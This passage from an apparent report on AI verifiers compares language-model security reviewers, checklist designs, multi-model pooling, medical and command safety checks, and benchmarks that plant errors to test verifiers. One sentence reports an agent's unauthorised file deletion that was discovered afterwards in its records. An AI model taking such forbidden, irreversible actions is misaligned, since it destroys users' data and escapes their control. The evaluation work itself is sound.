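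Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether any finding explained the known fault. A finding that pointed to the right line but gave the wrong explanation earned no credit. Opus was also one of the models under test, but replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge changed the result on only seven of Opus's 265 reviews.

The table gives detection rates, overall and for the two largest classes of fault. Memory faults let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch. The last column shows the share of repaired changes for which the model still reported something.

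| Model | All faults | Memory faults | Logic errors | Repaired changes with a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78% | 84% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-6 sol | 76% | 82% | 67% | 83% |
| GLM 5.3 | 75% | 86% | 63% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74% | 86% | 62% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 69% | 44% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 56% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| GPT-6 luna | 55% | 69% | 44% | 63% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32% | 40% | 19% | 76% |

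The differences among the top four could be chance. On average, the eight models detected 73% of memory faults, 63% of integer overflows (calculations whose result is too large to store) and 51% of logic errors. They detected 44% of concurrency faults, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, but there were only ten of those. Twenty-three faults, 13 of them logic errors, were not found by any model. About a third of all the logic errors came from V8, the hardest project, but even outside V8 every model did worse on logic errors.

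In 68% of the misses, a model reported a problem in a file that contained the fault but gave the wrong explanation. In curl, a tool for transferring data, a nine-line change left part of a request pointing to memory that the program later released. All eight models flagged that file, but four reported that the program failed to release the memory, and the GPT models reported a logic bug.

Detection also fell from 70% for faults that could be explained from one file to 38% for those that needed five or more. Larger changes tend to involve more files, but the drop remained among changes of similar size. This is a particular problem for a procedure that depends on tracing input through a program, because the trace often leaves the file where it began.

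The study doesn't measure false alarms. The judge credited a finding only if the known fault was still in the code, so it credited none on the repaired changes. The last column of the table doesn't measure false alarms either, because repaired code may contain other real faults. Even so, Opus reported something on 85% of repaired changes, so a developer using it couldn't treat the presence of a report as a warning.

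The study also does not compare security review with general review, because every model had a security instruction. It does compare two specialised systems with the same models working without them. With OpenAI's Codex Security, GPT-5.6 sol's detection rate fell from 56% to 47%, mostly because the system more often reported nothing. With Anthropic's Defending Code harness, Opus 5.5's rate rose from 74% to 82% on the 260 changes that the harness completed. The number of findings per change also rose, from 2.5 to 8.4, and the typical cost was about ten times as high.

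Those two results look partly like opposite shifts in the reporting threshold. But the Anthropic system also found all ten concurrency faults and six faults that no model had found directly, so it seems to have extended the search as well. The reports on those six contained 14 to 32 findings each, so a developer would have had to read a lot to benefit.

### Thirty-eight specialised prompts

Another approach is to divide a broad security instruction into many narrow ones. *iCodeReviewer* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with 38 sets of prompts, each written by experienced developers for one type of security fault. Running all of them on every piece of code would risk false alarms, so an ordinary program first analyses the code and selects the relevant ones.

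The trigger for each set combines something in the code that could cause trouble with an operation that might mishandle it. For example, a pointer holds the location of some data, and a program can crash if it follows a pointer that holds no valid location. The system checks for this fault only if the code contains a pointer and follows it. Likewise, it doesn't check for unreleased memory if the code never reserves any.

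To look for unreleased memory, the selected prompts have the model work out what the called functions do, list the paths from where the program reserves memory to the end of the function, and check whether any path fails to release it. For complicated faults, the model judges separate statements, and a fixed rule combines the judgments. For instance, the system reports an integer overflow if the result of a calculation is used somewhere dangerous and nothing checks the numbers that go into the calculation. In a last call, the model reconsiders the findings and drops any that seem unreasonable.

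Peng and colleagues tested the system on 682 programs from a company's past reviews, about half of which had a known security fault. The table compares four ways of using the same model, Qwen-2.5 72B.

| Method | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One open request for security faults | 41% | 74% |
| One request with a list of fault types | 31% | 62% |
| One simple question for each selected type | 43% | 75% |
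| The full system | 63% | 75% |

Adding a list of fault types to a single prompt made the model worse on both measures and also lowered the detection rate of a second model, DeepSeek R1. Selecting the relevant types and asking about each one separately brought performance back to about the level of the open request. The large gain came from the steps for checking for each fault. Porter, Votta and Basili similarly found that people detected more faults with a procedure than with a list of questions.

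Software engineers who read the system's comments rated 54% as accurate and specific and 40% as misleading. In a one-week trial on one production line, developers accepted 84% of its comments on C and C++ code and 71% on Java. Acceptance remained low on a second production line, where the software was more specialised.

The system doesn't cover missing permission checks, but its method could, because something present in the code can trigger a search for something absent. For example, code that reserves memory triggers the question of whether the program releases it. A call to `payments.pay` could trigger the question of who may receive the money, but a developer would have to write that question.

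### Extra knowledge for the repair

Security knowledge can also be given to the model that repairs the code. In Surikov's *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), four Claude models wrote Python programs for 26 tasks that tend to produce security faults. A validator, which was a model acting as a security verifier, examined each program, and the scanners CodeQL and Bandit checked it separately. The model that had written the program then revised it using the validator's findings, known attack techniques, past examples of similar faults and advice on safe Python. In a second version of the pipeline, that model also received the scanners' warnings.

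The validator received neither the added knowledge nor the warnings, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have helped it find more. The experiment measured the scanner warnings left after the repair, which fell from an average of 1.34 per program to 0.78 in the first version and 0.58 in the second. The second result overstates how well the repair worked, because the model had already been given warnings from the same scanners that scored it.

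The study also didn't test repair without the validator's findings, so we can't tell how much the validator or the added knowledge contributed. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced a new type of warning, depending on the model and the version. The scanners in Duarte and colleagues' experiment found none of the permission faults, so a program with no warnings could still have one, such as paying refunds to strangers.

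### Demonstrating the harm

A finding supported only by argument depends on several claims all being true. For the ownership fault, the attacker must be able to choose the order number, earlier code must not check the owner, and the payment must go through. If the argument depends on five independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, it has a 59% chance of being right. A working demonstration tests all the claims at once in the actual program.

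In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked Claude Code to review nine small office scripts for common vulnerabilities, explain each one and list no more than five per script. It listed five for every script. Some of the findings were probably serious, but others concerned unused code or the lack of a time limit on a web request, so you couldn't use the count to tell a dangerous script from a fairly safe one.

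Maintainers who have to check such reports may stop accepting them. *Refute-or-Promote* notes that curl closed its bug bounty programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

A demonstration can still mislead if it runs under the wrong conditions. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, each with a demonstration. Many were false alarms. The agents had tested the attacks on copies they set up themselves, and some worked only because those copies lacked settings that the real sites had. A demonstration that calls `refund` directly could also mislead, because it skips any ownership check in the code that normally calls the function.

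Someone also has to define what counts as harm. A crash is easy to recognise, but a refund to the wrong customer looks like any other payment. *MobileCybench* (2026) handles this with probes, small programs that check whether an attack has broken a particular security rule. It includes 495 of them for 13 Android applications. A probe for the shop would compare the recipient of each refund with the owner of the order. It would detect any attack that sent a refund to the wrong person, including attacks nobody foresaw when writing it.

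A fault may be real even if a verifier can't demonstrate it, as *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) points out. Some faults leave no visible sign when they occur. Yang and colleagues describe a concurrency fault in Firefox that let one part of the program change text while another part was reading it. The tool that detects memory faults reported no error when the relevant code ran. In FreeType, a library for drawing fonts, the program read past the end of some data, but it had reserved more memory than it needed, so the extra space hid the mistake. People had to read the code to settle both cases.

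Other faults, such as the refund function's missing log, do their harm only later, so a demonstration has nothing to show at the time.

### Medical advice and commands

Outside code, a safety fault often involves no attacker. A patient may follow dangerous advice in good faith, or an agent may run a destructive command while trying to help. The verifier can keep most of the procedure by replacing the attacker with the person who relies on the work and checking what would happen if that person did exactly what the work recommends.

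Suppose a model recommends ibuprofen for back pain and gives the usual adult dose. A plain verifier may check the dose and accept the answer. A safety verifier looks for patients the advice could harm, and should identify those who take the blood thinner warfarin, because taking both drugs can cause serious bleeding. Every statement in the answer may be true, but, as with the missing ownership check, it lacks a safeguard, in this case a warning to people who shouldn't follow the advice.

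For a command, the verifier needs to know what it could destroy, whether anyone can undo it and whether the user agreed to it. Suppose an agent wants to free some disk space and proposes this:

```bash
rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*
```

The command deletes everything in the directory named in `BUILD_DIR`. If `BUILD_DIR` is blank, the command applies to the top of the file system instead. A verifier may approve the command if it checks only whether the build directory gets cleared. Checking what else the command could delete gives the verifier a reason to consider a blank name.

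Demonstration is less useful here. A verifier can't test dangerous advice on a patient, so its evidence has to come from sources such as prescribing guidance and the patient's record. It can test a command on a disposable copy of the files, or list what the command would delete, but the test is reliable only if the copy matches the real system closely enough.

All the security review experiments above concern software, and their detection rates may not carry over to other kinds of work. Shin's test of a second model on radiology reports and Fox and colleagues' pipeline for clinical notes come closer to safety review, because both looked for critical omissions. But neither compared a safety instruction with a plain one on advice that contained dangerous errors, so neither shows how many such errors the instruction would help a verifier catch.

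False alarms could be a bigger problem with medical advice than with code. Almost any treatment could harm somebody, so a verifier that looks for possible harm will nearly always find some. If it adds a warning for every rare condition, patients may stop reading the warnings. It should also estimate how likely and how serious the harm is, and request information that would show whether the patient is at risk, such as which medicines they take.

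A verifier has to examine a destructive command before the agent runs it. Abdo and Brom discovered their agent's unauthorised deletion by reading its records afterwards, and a verifier that works this way can report a deletion but can't reverse it.

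## Do the designs catch different errors, and does combining them help?

Each of the three designs most directly exposes a different fault in the refund function. The table compares the designs on eight error classes, which overlap somewhat (the fault at $500 is a wrong value, a boundary case and an unmet requirement). "Shown" means an experiment measured the design, or something close to it, on errors of that class. "Inferred" means the entry is based only on how the design works.

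| Error class | Adversarial | Checklist | Red-team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or step | Shown: catches many in code and proofs | Inferred: catches it if an item covers that value | Inferred: catches it if it helps an attacker |
| Boundary case | Inferred: strong, because counterexamples tend to lie at limits | Inferred: depends on how exactly the item words the limit | Shown for integer overflows only |
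| Contradiction between parts | Inferred: catches it if both parts are in view | Partly shown: naming the comparisons raised detection overall | Inferred: rarely looks for it |
| Unmet requirement | Inferred: catches some | Shown: stating the broken rule exposed 20 of 21 bugs, up from 11 | Inferred: catches it if the rule protects someone |
| Omission | Shown: weak on clinical notes | Shown: better when the verifier lists the facts first | Inferred: finds missing safeguards only |
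| Exploitable flaw | Partly shown: a general audit found 3 of 30 | Shown: a bare list of fault types lowered detection, and a procedure for each type raised it | Shown: a route-by-route search found 19 of 30 |
| Harm that breaks no stated rule | Inferred: misses most, having no claim to refute | Inferred: misses it unless the list's author thought of it | Shown for permission checks, inferred for advice and commands |
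| Wrong specification | Inferred: accepts work that follows it | Inferred: enforces the mistake | Inferred: may notice if the result is harmful |

Fourteen of the 24 entries are based only on inference. Most of the measured ones can't be ranked against each other, because they come from different models, materials and scoring rules.

Adding more verifiers may not help with the last row. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, collected 110 short Python programs that had passed the tests their author could see but failed hidden ones. Three auditor models read the programs repeatedly, and none flagged 57 of them. Two models later judged that for 44 of those 57, the task description didn't settle what the hidden tests expected. That figure is uncertain because both raters were models and one had run the study. The refund specification has a similar gap, since it doesn't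 settle whether a customer may split one large refund into two.

### The arithmetic of overlap

Suppose two verifiers each find 40 of 100 errors. If 20 of the errors they find are the same, together they find 40 + 40 − 20 = 60. If 35 are the same, together they find 45. The second verifier is equally good in both cases, but it finds 20 errors that the first missed in one case and 5 in the other.

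A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of errors both verifiers found divided by the number at least one of them found. It is 20/60, or 33%, for the first pair and 35/45, or 78%, for the second. If the two verifiers found errors independently, they would share about 16 and find about 64 together. Real pairs usually share more than that because some errors are easy for any verifier to find.

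Combining verifiers also combines their false alarms. Suppose each verifier reports 30 false alarms along with its 40 real errors, and 5 of the false alarms are common to both, so the pair reports 55. One verifier alone has a precision of 40/70, or 57%. Keeping everything that either verifier reports lowers precision to 60/115, or 52%, for the pair that shares 20 real errors, and to 45/100, or 45%, for the pair that shares 35. If we keep only the findings that both report, the pair that shares 35 does better, with 35 real errors and 5 false alarms, compared with 20 and 5 for the other pair. Verifiers that overlap heavily on real errors are therefore more useful for confirming each other's findings than for finding additional errors.

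### Changing the instruction

The nearest thing to a comparison of the three designs is a small test in an appendix to *When Does a Second Model Help?* Three models each reviewed two C libraries from three perspectives: an attacker looking for exploits, a defender looking for ways to limit damage, and an architect judging the design. The average overlap (Jaccard index) was 23% between reviews by the same model from two perspectives, and 15% between reviews by two models from the same perspective.

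Both figures are low, which might mean that the perspectives found different faults, or that the verifiers reported errors that don't exist, since false findings would also overlap little. Nobody checked whether the findings were real. One model returned nothing for the smaller library from two of the three perspectives.

Dong gives better evidence that an instruction can change what an auditor finds. When the auditor's rules included an extra sentence telling it to find what the visible tests didn't cover, detection rose by 30.9 percentage points, but the share of correct programs it flagged also rose, by 20.7 points.

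Adding models helped less. Eight readings by one model flagged 30.0% of the faulty programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. Pooling twenty readings from three models raised those figures to 48.2% and 36.0%. The extra sentence raised detection by 31 points, compared with 18 for the extra models, with about the same increase in false alarms. Dong didn't test the two changes against each other, and the sentence had an unusual advantage because every faulty program in the set had already passed the visible tests. The instruction therefore directed attention to exactly where the remaining errors had to be. I expect a smaller gain on an ordinary mix of code.

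### Changing the model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* reports a larger experiment by Song, whose earlier one found that a second round of review added mostly false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. The 900 review sessions covered ten arrangements. Claude reviewed its own work in four, and GPT-5.4 or one of two Gemini models reviewed it in the other six.

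In the main comparison, Claude reviewed each artifact in a new session and matched 56 of the 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4 matched 64. They matched 35 of the same errors, so together they matched 85, or 56.7%. Two Claude reviews together matched 64, or 42.7%. The 14-point difference is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 7 to 22 points.

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was the better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model. On the 29 artifacts where every session worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82, a gain of 4 points that wasn't significant. The result also depends on which runs are paired. Claude's three runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline pair used the best of them. Across other combinations of runs, mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7% of errors.

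The mixed pair also found fewer errors than two independent verifiers would be expected to find. If verifiers that found 56 and 64 of 150 errors were independent, they would share about 24 and find about 96 between them. These two found 85, so they tended to miss the same errors.

The arrangements differed in the reviewing model and in the material it was given, such as the original request or the conversation that produced the work. Every reviewer was given essentially the same five questions, about facts, contradictions, problems in real use, possible misunderstandings and missing content. The results therefore don't compare adversarial, checklist and red-team instructions, but they can be split by error class because each artifact contained one planted error of each kind.

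| Planted error | Claude Opus 4.6, new session | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 48% | 58% |
| Contradiction | 37% | 53% |
| Problem in real use | 13% | 26% |
| Something a reader could misunderstand | 19% | 34% |
| Something missing | 19% | 21% |

GPT-5.4 did better than Claude in every row, but only slightly on missing content, even though in this comparison it was given the original request and Claude wasn't. Changing the model seems a poor substitute for a procedure that lists what the work should contain. The paper doesn't test these differences for statistical significance.

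The results also depended on the kind of artifact. Claude had the highest F1 on code, but on documents all six arrangements with an outside model beat all four Claude arrangements. An outside model also adds its own false alarms. A keyword search attributed 187 of 1,995 false alarms to the reviewer's training, and most of those claimed that a feature or tool of the generating model didn't exist.

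Song audited the records before the analysis and excluded two groups of sessions. One was a whole run of Claude reviewing its work in the original conversation. Of its finding descriptions, 92% appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, so nobody could confirm that they were unedited model output. The other was 14 failed calls to outside models, which an earlier analysis had scored as reviews with no findings.

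The audit couldn't confirm everything that remained, because the other Claude sessions have no raw output to check against. An automatic matcher determined which errors each review had found, and it could count an error as found when the review named the right line but gave the wrong explanation. It also compared the reviews' wording with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main run were in English, so it may have missed some errors that Claude found. The 14-point gain is therefore a reason to try a second model, but not a good estimate of how much one will help.

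### Blind spots that models share

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, asked ten models to find bugs in 20 software projects as they stood in January 2025, then compared the reports with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best configuration found only 20.8% of them. A panel of models also checked reports that matched none of these bugs, and confirmed 84% of them as real bugs.

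Models from different developers reported similar mixes of bugs. Wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a kind of input the program should accept, made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. Two models can report similar types of bugs without reporting the same ones, so a second model may still report bugs the first didn't, but it probably won't correct the bias towards faults visible in a single line.

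Dividing the code among separate sessions helped more than any choice of model. Agents asked to audit a whole project found under 1% of the bugs, and giving each session a small group of files raised that rate roughly tenfold.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) pooled the comments of Claude Haiku 4.5 with those of one other model on 150 code changes, and concluded that models largely find the same bugs. Its printed figures can't be right as labelled, because they show the detection rate falling when a second model's findings are added, which is impossible. If the precision and detection columns were swapped, a second model raised detection from 49% to between 63% and 69%, and lowered precision from 29% to about 20%. That gain in detection would contradict the paper's conclusion. I wouldn't use the study as evidence for or against combining models.

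### Pairing a model with fixed checks

Pairing a model with an ordinary program can be more useful than pairing it with another model, because the program fails for different reasons. Dong tested this on small reports of scientific results. A program checked whether every number in a report matched its stated source, and a model read the same files.

| Fault | Fixed checks | Model |
|---|---|---|
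| The report, results file and log disagree | 49 of 49 | Also received the program's findings |
| The same wrong result appears in all three | 0 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

The program couldn't detect a false result that someone had copied consistently, because there was no contradiction to find. The model usually caught it by working out the answer from the code. In one case the report gave 1000 for a quantity that the model calculated to be 1. Two of the model's 23 detections were based on faulty calculations.

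The model also flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean reports. Eight of the objections were correct, because the researcher had accidentally built defects into those eight reports. The other four were mistakes.

In a second test, on tables of scientific data, a program written from the documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty tables and the model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112. Both flagged 45 of the same tables, close to the 43 expected if their detections were independent. Of 140 clean tables, the program flagged none and the model flagged 4. The model detected a radius that was impossibly small given the spread of the other values, but it never detected duplicated rows or a shuffled column, which a few lines of code can find. All the tables were short and the researcher had inserted the faults, so the difference between what the two methods catch may be less clear in real data.

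### Four specialised agents

CodeX-Verify, described in *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025), is built on the idea that specialized agents should catch different errors. Its four agents check Python code for correctness, security, performance and style. They apply fixed rules and don't use a language model to read the code. For example, the security agent looks for passwords in the code, and the performance agent counts nested loops.

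On 99 programs, 71 of them faulty, the system caught 76% of the faulty ones and rejected 50% of the sound ones. The agents' scores had correlations between 0.05 and 0.25. Low correlation doesn't establish that the agents find different bugs, though Rajan takes it as confirmation. Scores would also be uncorrelated if two agents raised false alarms at random, or if one of them hardly ever reported anything.

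Rajan also tested all 15 combinations of agents, but on only 29 programs. Average accuracy rose by 14.9 points with a second agent, 13.5 with a third and 11.2 with a fourth. These averages mix strong and weak combinations, and the share that include the correctness agent grows with the number of agents, from one of the four single-agent systems to half of the pairs, three of the four trios and the full system. The last column, calculated from the published results, holds that share constant.

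| Number of agents | Average accuracy, all combinations | Average accuracy, combinations with the correctness agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.8% | 75.9% |
| 2 | 47.7% | 74.7% |
| 3 | 61.2% | 73.6% |
| 4 | 72.4% | 72.4% |

Once the system includes the correctness agent, adding specialists lowers accuracy slightly. The best pair, correctness and performance, reached 79.3%, judging two more programs correctly than the full system did. The published rates imply that 24 of the 29 programs were faulty, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 83%, more than any combination of agents.

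Rajan proves that, under certain assumptions, several agents carry more information about whether code is faulty than one does. The proof concerns the information available, which a poor rule for combining the agents can waste. Adding the security agent to the correctness agent cut the detection rate from 79% to 71%. The rate couldn't have fallen if the system had kept every rejection that either agent made.

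### Review systems in use

Companies now run specialised reviewers on large amounts of code. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven models reading each proposed change in separate sessions. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering standards and the instruction files that coding agents use. Each is told what to flag and what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, must ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions.

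A stronger model acts as coordinator. It merges duplicate findings, drops speculative ones and checks uncertain ones against the source code, then decides whether to approve the change. A critical finding blocks approval, but a single warning in otherwise clean code does not.

All the figures are Cloudflare's own. In 30 days the system reviewed 48,095 changes and reported 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. The code quality reviewer produced nearly half of them. Cloudflare says the security reviewer had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but by its counts the code quality reviewer's proportion was 8.6%. Engineers overrode the system on 0.6% of changes. That rate is weak evidence about false alarms, because most findings don't block anything and engineers can ignore them.

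One of the seven, described in Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, is close to a checklist verifier. An agent extracts short statements of what code "must" or "should" do from more than 60 standards documents. The reviewer can withhold approval only when code breaks a "must" in a standard that the company has decided to enforce. It has flagged almost 230,000 violations and withheld approval for nearly 16,000 of them. Cloudflare is moving rules that a program can check into ordinary tools, which report a violation in milliseconds.

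Anthropic's system is similar. According to its product documentation, *Code Review*, several agents each look for a different class of issue, then another step checks their findings against how the code behaves. Customers can add their own rules, and one sample rule limits every database query to the caller's own organisation. A rule like that would lead a reviewer towards the refund function's missing ownership check.

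Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the system found something in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines and 31% of changes under 50 lines, and that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. These are again the company's own figures. Engineers may not mark every finding they disagree with, so the true false-alarm rate could be much higher.

Neither company compares its specialist reviewers with a single reviewer on code with known errors. Cloudflare says its first attempt, one model with one rough prompt, was very noisy, but gives no numbers. The two systems show that using specialist reviewers is practical at scale, but not how much of the benefit comes from specialization.

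### What each added pass costs

Cloudflare spends an average of $0.20 to review a trivial change, which gets a coordinator and one reviewer, and $1.68 to review a change that gets the full set of reviewers. Larger changes also take more reading, so the extra reviewers account for only part of the difference. The coordinator's models account for about half of the bill, so combining the findings costs roughly as much as producing them. Anthropic says its average review costs $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes. Customers who have every update to a change reviewed pay each time.

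The benefit shrinks with more passes. In Song's larger experiment, adding GPT-5.4 to Claude caught 29 more planted errors across the 30 artifacts. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to that pair took 30 more reviews and caught two more errors.

A reader's time can easily cost more than running the model. The second round in Song's earlier experiment raised nearly nine new false alarms for each new real error it found. If someone needs ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm, they spend almost an hour and a half on false alarms for each new real error.

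Improving an existing pass can cost less than adding another. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of models that review hardware designs, asking for the reasoning before the verdict produced the largest improvement. Dong found that replacing the usual auditor with GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, raised detection by 11.5 points with the same number of readings and almost no change in false alarms. If a team does add another pass, *RTLReviewBench* recommends using a different model, or running a simulation to settle disagreements, rather than asking the same model again.

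### Order and independence

None of these studies compared one order of passes with another, so the case for any order is practical. For the refund function, a sensible sequence would be:

1. Run the existing tests and any fixed checks, which are cheap and rarely wrong about what they cover.
2. Work through the specification as a checklist. If a whole feature is missing, the programmer should add it before anyone spends money attacking code that is about to change.
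3. Give the completed code to an adversarial verifier and a red-team verifier in separate sessions. They can work at the same time.
4. Merge findings that have the same cause, then have a refuter or a test challenge each one.
5. Repair the confirmed faults and run the tests again.

The verifiers in the third step shouldn't see each other's conclusions or the checklist's answers. A verifier that reads "ownership: no problem found" may check ownership less carefully, and one that reads a confident false finding may repeat it. Either way, the verifiers' results overlap more and the second pass adds less.

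This advice is common, but there is little direct evidence for it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* mentions a pilot in which later reviewers could see earlier conclusions and simply agreed with them, but the pilot comes from the same author's unreviewed work. In the pilot for Song's earlier experiment, telling reviewers not to criticise their question-and-answer exchange with the author reduced false alarms only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artifact.

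The main results of that experiment seem to favour second-round reviewers that saw the exchange, which had a higher F1 (0.303) than fresh ones that saw only the artifact (0.263). Much of the gap arises because the scoring penalises reviewers for repeating errors found in the first round. Without the repeats, precision was 26% for the reviewers that saw the exchange and 24% for the fresh ones. A coordinator can merge repeats, and independence then has little downside.

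Some later steps need the earlier findings. A refuter has to know the claim it is challenging. After a repair, a reviewer has to check that each reported fault is gone, so Cloudflare gives its coordinator the previous review. But a verifier looking for new faults introduced by the repair should start with the code alone.

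## How can a verifier be tested before anyone relies on it?

Every published detection rate comes from particular models, instructions and materials, so it's a weak guide to how a verifier will do on somebody else's work. A team can measure its own verifier in six steps:

1. Collect artifacts like those the verifier will meet, with the same surrounding material.
2. Plant errors in copies of them, covering every error class that matters.
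3. Keep sound copies as controls.
4. Decide what counts as finding an error before running anything.
5. Run each design several times at equal cost.
6. Report the detection rate for each error class, along with the false rejection rate on the controls.

### Planting the errors

The shop could start from a corrected refund function, which requires approval only for refunds above $500, writes a log and checks who owns the order. It could then make copies of the function and change one thing in each.

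| Error class | Change |
|---|---|
| Wrong value | `>` becomes `>=` in the approval test |
| Omission | The line that writes the log disappears |
| Broken invariant | The ownership check disappears |
| Fault between functions | The calling function passes dollars instead of cents |
| None (control) | No change, though the whole cents may attract a false alarm |

If each copy contains one error, it's clear which error the verifier should name when it rejects that copy. A few copies with several errors will show whether the verifier stops after finding the first.

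Deleting something doesn't always create an error. If `payments.pay` also writes a log, the second copy is still sound. Fox and colleagues had this problem when they tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes. A panel of models approved only 71 of 126 attempts. It rejected the others mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

The errors also need a severity grade, or a verifier that catches trivial errors will look as good as one that catches serious ones. When two models graded the importance of clinical details without guidance, their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With a written rubric, agreement was 0.66, but that comparison also used different models and a different set of details.

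### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 machine learning papers. GPT-4.1 rewrote a paragraph in each copy so that it contradicted a point the paper made. People who rated how natural 50 of the contradictions sounded judged that 34% didn't follow coherently from one sentence to the next, and that 8% were obviously AI-generated.

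A verifier could catch such an error by noticing the clumsy join, without understanding the contradiction. Teo and colleagues argue that this should make their test easier than real reviewing, so poor scores are still informative. That's reasonable, but an easier test also makes good scores harder to trust.

Their own reviewing system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. On papers that researchers had withdrawn because of a real error, it identified the stated error in 16% or 26% of cases, depending on how strictly a judge model compared the system's findings with the withdrawal notice. Unnatural wording can't explain the whole difference, because most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning papers, and some withdrawal notices were too vague to match.

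A simple precaution is to give a sample of the altered artifacts to a reader who doesn't know where the errors are. If that reader can pick out the altered passages by style alone, the errors need rewriting.

### How FLAWS inserts and locates errors

*FLAWS* controls the difficulty of planted errors more tightly. Its researchers took 623 papers accepted by a 2025 machine learning conference and had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 separately plant errors in them. Each model listed a paper's main claims and altered one or more passages to undermine each claim. A new session of the same model discarded alterations whose wording revealed the error or that looked too easy to find. The model then read the altered paper after being told that one claim had been undermined, and the researchers discarded any error it found.

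GPT 5 found just over half of the errors that reached this last filter, and Gemini found just under half. The final set has one error in each of 713 altered papers. People checked 59 errors from each model and judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT 5's valid.

An altered passage can make other passages wrong too. For example, changing what an algorithm is supposed to achieve may make a later statement about its running time false. Another model session therefore listed every passage the error affected, and a verifier earned credit for pointing to any of them. Each verifier could return up to ten excerpts, with the most serious first.

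| Model | Found in first excerpt | Found in first three | Found in first ten | Typical number returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9% | 19% | 39% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 6% | 16% | 35% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 9% | 16% | 23% | 4 to 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 13% | 22% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 16% | 20% | 4 |

DeepSeek and Gemini are almost level after three excerpts but far apart after ten, largely because Gemini usually stops at four. A team should therefore compare verifiers on only as many findings as somebody will read.

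The researchers had removed the errors that the planting model found, so these percentages don't estimate how many errors a verifier would catch in ordinary papers. All five models date from 2025. The score counts only the errors found, not how many of the other excerpts were false alarms.

A single run isn't enough to test a verifier. GPT 5 found 31% of its own errors in the final set, although it had missed all of them during filtering. The second search used a more lenient matching rule and a different file format, which may explain part of the difference, but chance variation between runs probably contributed too.

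### Controls and disputed labels

A control is useful only if it is sound. Fox and colleagues found an average of 10.7 important discrepancies per note in one public collection of clinicians' notes and 7.1 in another. If a team used those notes as controls, it would count many of the verifier's correct objections as false alarms. Even after repairs, 17 of the 98 notes failed the strictest check.

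When people and a verifier disagree, the verifier's score can change greatly depending on who is right. Suppose clinicians find errors in 60 of 1,000 AI-written notes, and an automated reviewer flags 240, including all 60. The reviewer's score depends on whether its other 180 flags are wrong.

| | All 180 are wrong | 120 of the 180 are right |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty notes | 60 | 180 |
| Reviewer's precision | 25% | 75% |
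| Reviewer's false rejection rate | 19% | 7% |
| Clinicians' detection rate | 100% | 33% |

The reviewer's output is identical in both columns. The second possibility is realistic, since GPT-5 found critical errors in several olympiad proofs that human graders had given full marks. Other experts should examine a sample of the disputed notes, without knowing who flagged them, to find out which column is closer to the truth. They should also examine some notes that both sides passed, because the table counts those as error-free.

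### What counts as finding an error

For the fault at exactly $500, a strict rule might credit the verifier only for reporting that the function wrongly requires approval at that amount. A lenient rule might also accept "the approval test looks wrong". Either rule can be reasonable, but the choice affects the result.

Teo and colleagues scored AI reviews of withdrawn papers under a strict rule and a lenient one. The system AI Reviewer beat AgentReview 9.0% to 5.7% under the strict rule, but AgentReview led 18.5% to 13.7% under the lenient one. The researchers had added the lenient rule after noticing that the strict one rejected some reasonable matches. For example, a review got no credit under the strict rule for saying that the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 wasn't convincingly established, even though the withdrawal notice mentioned a flaw in Lemma 9.

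They published both results, so readers can see the effect of changing the rule. A team that changes its rule after seeing the scores and publishes only one result could choose the winner without meaning to.

When a model applies the rule, the team has to test that model too. In one easy test, Teo and colleagues gave reviews of unaltered papers to their judge model and asked whether each review had found a contradiction that wasn't in the paper. The right answer was always no, and the judge gave it 99.9% of the time. But it recognised only 86.8% of real detections. With that judge, a verifier that found 60% of the errors would score about 52%.

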